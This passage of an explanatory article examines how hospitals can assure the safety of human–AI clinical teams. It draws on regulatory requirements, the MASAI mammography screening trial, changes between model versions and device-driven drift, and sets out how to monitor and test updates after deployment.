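The 90% figure also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the wards each week and 20 deteriorate. The tool alerts for 18 of those 20. If it also alerts for 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 false alarms, so nearly three in four alerts are false. Nurses who learn this may reasonably stop hurrying to respond to alerts.

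In the trial, 6% of patients waited too long, and the upper 95% bound is about 9%, which is under the limit of 10%. That bound assumes that the patients' results are independent, which is one doubt the hospital should record, since a few slow nurses could account for many of the delays. There are others:

- **The claim may be false at night.** If 12 of the 18 delays happened among the 100 patients who deteriorated at night, the night rate is 12%. The hospital would have to add night staff and test again, or limit the claim to the day.
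- **The trial may have missed some failures.** Nobody records a delay for a patient whose deterioration nobody noticed. Experts could check for this by reviewing a random sample of patients' records.
- **The trial wards may be unusual.** If they had one nurse for every four patients and other wards have one for every eight, the result may not carry over.

The component evidence is still worth having. If the trial had gone badly, the hospital would want to know whether the tool had missed patients or nurses had ignored it.

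### What official bodies ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, overrule it and stop it. These are design requirements, and a system can have a well-designed stop button that nobody presses in time. The article sets no minimum share of the AI's mistakes that people must catch, though the word "effectively" may give a regulator grounds to ask for evidence.

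The article doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems embedded in regulated products, and National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. If the alerting tool counts as a high-risk medical device, the hospital's supplier has until 2 August 2028 to comply.

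The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, comes closer to asking for a joint result. In 2021 it published ten guiding principles for medical AI with its Canadian and British counterparts. Under one of them, developers should focus on the performance of the human–AI team, not just the model. This is the right thing to measure, but the principle is not binding, and it doesn't require a trial or specify a level of performance. The FDA can still ask for a study with users when it reviews a particular device.

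The US Department of Defense (DoD) goes furthest. Its manual on operational testing, DoD (2024), requires testers to evaluate how the AI model interacts with the human–machine team and with the whole system. They must assess how often the system does its tasks correctly and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. In effect, they must measure joint outcomes, though each programme sets its own passing score. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover teams that work with language models.

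A separate guidebook, DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), covers testing during development. It calls for testing three things early, partly to avoid costly rework: human–systems integration (how well a design suits the people who will use it), human–machine teaming, and calibrated trust (trust that matches what the system can do). Calibrated trust is worth testing, but as with other measures of trust, a good result wouldn't show that the team makes few mistakes.

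The National Academies describe human readiness levels as a scale from 1 to 9, set out in a 2021 US standard, for how mature a system's human–systems integration is. The upper levels call for tests with representative users, so a high level should mean that someone has observed the joint system at work. But the level measures how far the integration work has progressed, not how well the team performs. Two alerting tools could both reach a high level even if patients wait too long twice as often with one as with the other.

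A hospital could therefore comply with Article 14, follow the FDA's principle and buy a tool with a high readiness level, and still not know how many of its patients would wait too long.

### A trial of a whole arrangement

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), provides rare direct evidence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk X-rays.

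The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. These include cancers the readers missed and fast-growing ones that weren't yet visible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

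| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new arrangement is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI arrangement narrowly passed because the upper limit of the interval, 1.18, is below 1.20.

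The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval runs from a large fall to a moderate rise. ecancer nevertheless reports that AI-supported screening "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, more accurately calls the difference nonsignificant.

Sensitivity did rise significantly, but that figure also needs care because it counts only interval cancers and those found at screening. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have come to light after the two years, or never. Finding them raises sensitivity even if it prevents few interval cancers. Finding a cancer years earlier can still save a life,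 and the expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds should help to show whether finding the extra cancers benefits women.

The workload result is much clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' screen reading. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the arrangement for that reason alone, now that the trial has shown that a large increase in interval cancers is unlikely.

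The last row of the alerting tool's case needs this kind of evidence. The trial counted what happened to women under each complete arrangement, so nobody had to multiply error rates or guess how radiologists would react to a risk score. But the trial can't show which part of the arrangement led radiologists to find the extra cancers. It may have been the marks, the scores or having more time for the X-rays that mattered.

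### What one trial leaves unproved

MASAI tested one AI system on one type of X-ray machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The researchers acknowledge these limits, according to ecancer. They also didn't collect data on race or ethnicity.

Other clinics have used closely related software differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a German screening unit that added the same algorithm to its human readers, whereas in MASAI it replaced one of the two human readers for most women. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes an American institution where the interpreting radiologist made the final decision, using the AI's output only as advice, and there was no formal process for settling disagreements. None of its ten radiologists had used an AI tool for mammography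 before.

A hospital like the American one can't show that its team is safe just by citing MASAI. The trial showed that one radiologist with AI, or two for the riskiest X-rays, did about as well as two without it. It didn't compare one radiologist with AI to one without, which is the comparison a hospital needs if only one radiologist reads each X-ray.

The software has also changed. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results came out.

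### What happens to the evidence after a change

A hospital can use the formula for the cancer-detection tool to see which parts of the old evidence it can keep. The formula combined the tool's failure rate with the reader's failure rates when the tool succeeded and when it failed.

| What changes | What the hospital may be able to keep | What it has to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| **Case mix** | The team's failure rate on each class of cases | How common each class is now |
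| **Model** | How staff respond to right and wrong output | How often the new model is right, and whether staff still respond in the same way |
| **Interface** | How often the model is right | How staff respond |
| **Staffing** | How often the model is right | How the new staff respond, and how quickly |

Even the figures in the middle column are optimistic, because nurses who face a sicker set of patients may respond more slowly to each alert. If they do, the old failure rates no longer hold for any class.

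In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 old examinations from Norway's screening programme. The new version was better on the usual measure of AI accuracy. It gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old version.

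The old version gave 90 of the 200 interval cancers the top score of 10, and the new version gave it to 89. But 23 of these cancers moved up to a 10 and 24 moved down from it. Under MASAI's procedure, a score of 10 brings in a second radiologist, so the update would have added a second reader for 23 of these women and removed one for 24 others. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 would have gained a second reader and 11 would have lost one.

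Whether the new version helps depends on how radiologists respond to its scores. Among the healthy women whom radiologists had needlessly recalled, 31.4% received the top score of 10 from the new version, up from 25.2% with the previous one. Radiologists who see that score may be more inclined to recall these women again. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the effect on recalls and false positives, and so the net benefit in practice, remains unknown.

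A better model in the alerting tool could make a safety claim about the team false. Suppose that in the hospital's trial, patients waited too long in ten of the 270 cases where the tool alerted (3.7%) and eight of the 30 where it didn't (26.7%). A new version alerts for 95% of deteriorating patients instead of 90%, but produces twice as many false alarms. If nurses respond as before, the share of patients who wait too long should fall from 6% to about 4.9%. If the extra false alarms make nurses late for 10% of true alerts, the share rises to 10.8% and the claim is false.

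New equipment can have similar effects without any update to the AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system in the UK. They had used X-rays from around 2016 to set its threshold for recalling women. When they ran it on new X-rays at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

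The AI ranked X-rays as well as before, giving a breast with cancer a higher score than one without about 98% of the time in both the old data and the new. A hospital that monitored only this measure would have missed the problem, while its radiologists faced far more alerts than planned. There was already a sign of this in the older data, where the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose X-rays came from a newer machine, compared with 6.3% of those from an older model by the same manufacturer. Separate thresholds for each machine may help. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of another AI, such thresholds reduced the number of flagged X-rays by nearly a third.

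### Monitoring after deployment

In 2022, the National Academies found that DoD had no system for regularly checking whether the data its AI handled in use had drifted from the training data. They suggested logging unexpected behaviour, tracking how software changes affect people's work and asking users for feedback after each update. DoD's 2024 manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for when a change in the design or environment should trigger new tests. Under the manual, testers should also support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems appear.

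One way to set such criteria is statistical process control, a method from factories described in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Staff track a number over time, set limits for its normal variation and investigate when it goes outside them. The hospital with the alerting tool normally sees about 67 alerts per 1,000 patients each week. If the count varies only by chance, it should almost always stay between 43 and 91 (three standard deviations either way). After the update it would jump to about 117, so the hospital would almost certainly notice in the first week.

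The outcome the hospital cares about, whether patients wait too long, is much harder to monitor. With 20 deteriorating patients a week, about one normally waits too long, and after the harmful update about two would. By the same rule, the hospital would investigate only when five or more patients waited too long in one week. Reaching that threshold would take about four months on average, during which roughly 17 extra patients would wait too long. A chart that accumulates results over several weeks would usually detect the change sooner, but any chart would miss unrecorded delays.

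So a hospital needs both kinds of number. The alert rate, the share of alerts that nurses act on and the time they take change quickly, but none proves harm. More alerts may just reflect more flu cases. Kelly and colleagues found that recall rates varied a lot from week to week for both the AI and the human readers, and they warn that this makes drift hard to detect. Comparing the AI's rates with the human readers' can help, because a change in the patients should usually affect both, while a faulty update should affect mainly the AI. This works only if some people still read X-rays without seeing the AI's output.

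Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, also wants continuous monitoring. She told ecancer that health services need good data on how AI affects different screening programmes and how the effect may vary over time. Data on interval cancers, though, arrive about two years late.

### Does every update need a human trial?

The case against requiring a new trial for every version is mainly about time. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and took nearly five years from the first enrolment to the final results. If every version needed such a trial, clinics would always use old software, and some patients would be harmed by mistakes that a newer version would have avoided. Strigini and colleagues made a similar argument about the cancer-detection tool in 2003, when software changed much more slowly. Many updates are also too small to matter. If a new version gives the same output on 9,999 of 10,000 stored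 cases, a hospital would learn almost nothing from a trial.

However, tests without people can't detect the harm that matters most here. Larsen and colleagues reran old X-rays, so they could tell which women would lose a second reader but not what the remaining reader would do. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently, so they could count the alerts it would raise but couldn't tell whether anyone would still take them seriously after a month. An update could do better on both tests and still make the team worse, as the alerting tool's extra false alarms did.

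Trials of updates can also be faster than MASAI. A hospital's software could randomly assign each patient to the old or new version during ordinary care, and researchers could begin with outcomes that are known quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% drop in the number of cancers found at screening, they would need about 55,000 women in each group. Such a trial would be as large as MASAI, but Norway's programme screens about 250,000 women a year and could enrol enough of them in under six months. The researchers would still have to wait for the interval cancers, but they would learn of a serious drop in detection long before then.

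Feasibility therefore depends a lot on who runs the trial. The hospital with the alerting tool would need about 1,400 deteriorating patients, or roughly 70 weeks, to distinguish reliably between a version with which 6% of patients wait too long and one with which 10% do. By then it would probably have another update. Ten similar hospitals working together could finish in seven weeks, but they would have to use the tool in the same way, and the developer would have to leave enough time between updates for the trial.

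The testing an update needs should depend on what it changes, much as Kulveit and colleagues propose with their tiers of evaluation. A full trial for every update seems excessive, but a gain in the model's accuracy seems too little reason to accept one. Every new version should run on stored cases and then silently on current ones. If its output changes noticeably, a sample of the staff should work with it on cases where it is right and cases where it is badly wrong, as in Joint Activity Testing. A change in who makes the decision, or in how many people check it, creates a new arrangement and warrants a randomised trial. MASAI was a trial of such a change, from two readers to one for most women.

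The hospital should decide in advance what counts as a noticeable change and write that definition into the assurance case. For the alerting tool, the hospital could require a new study with nurses whenever an update changes the number of alerts by more than a fifth. The doubling of false alarms would then have triggered a study during the silent run, before any nurse received an alert from the new version.
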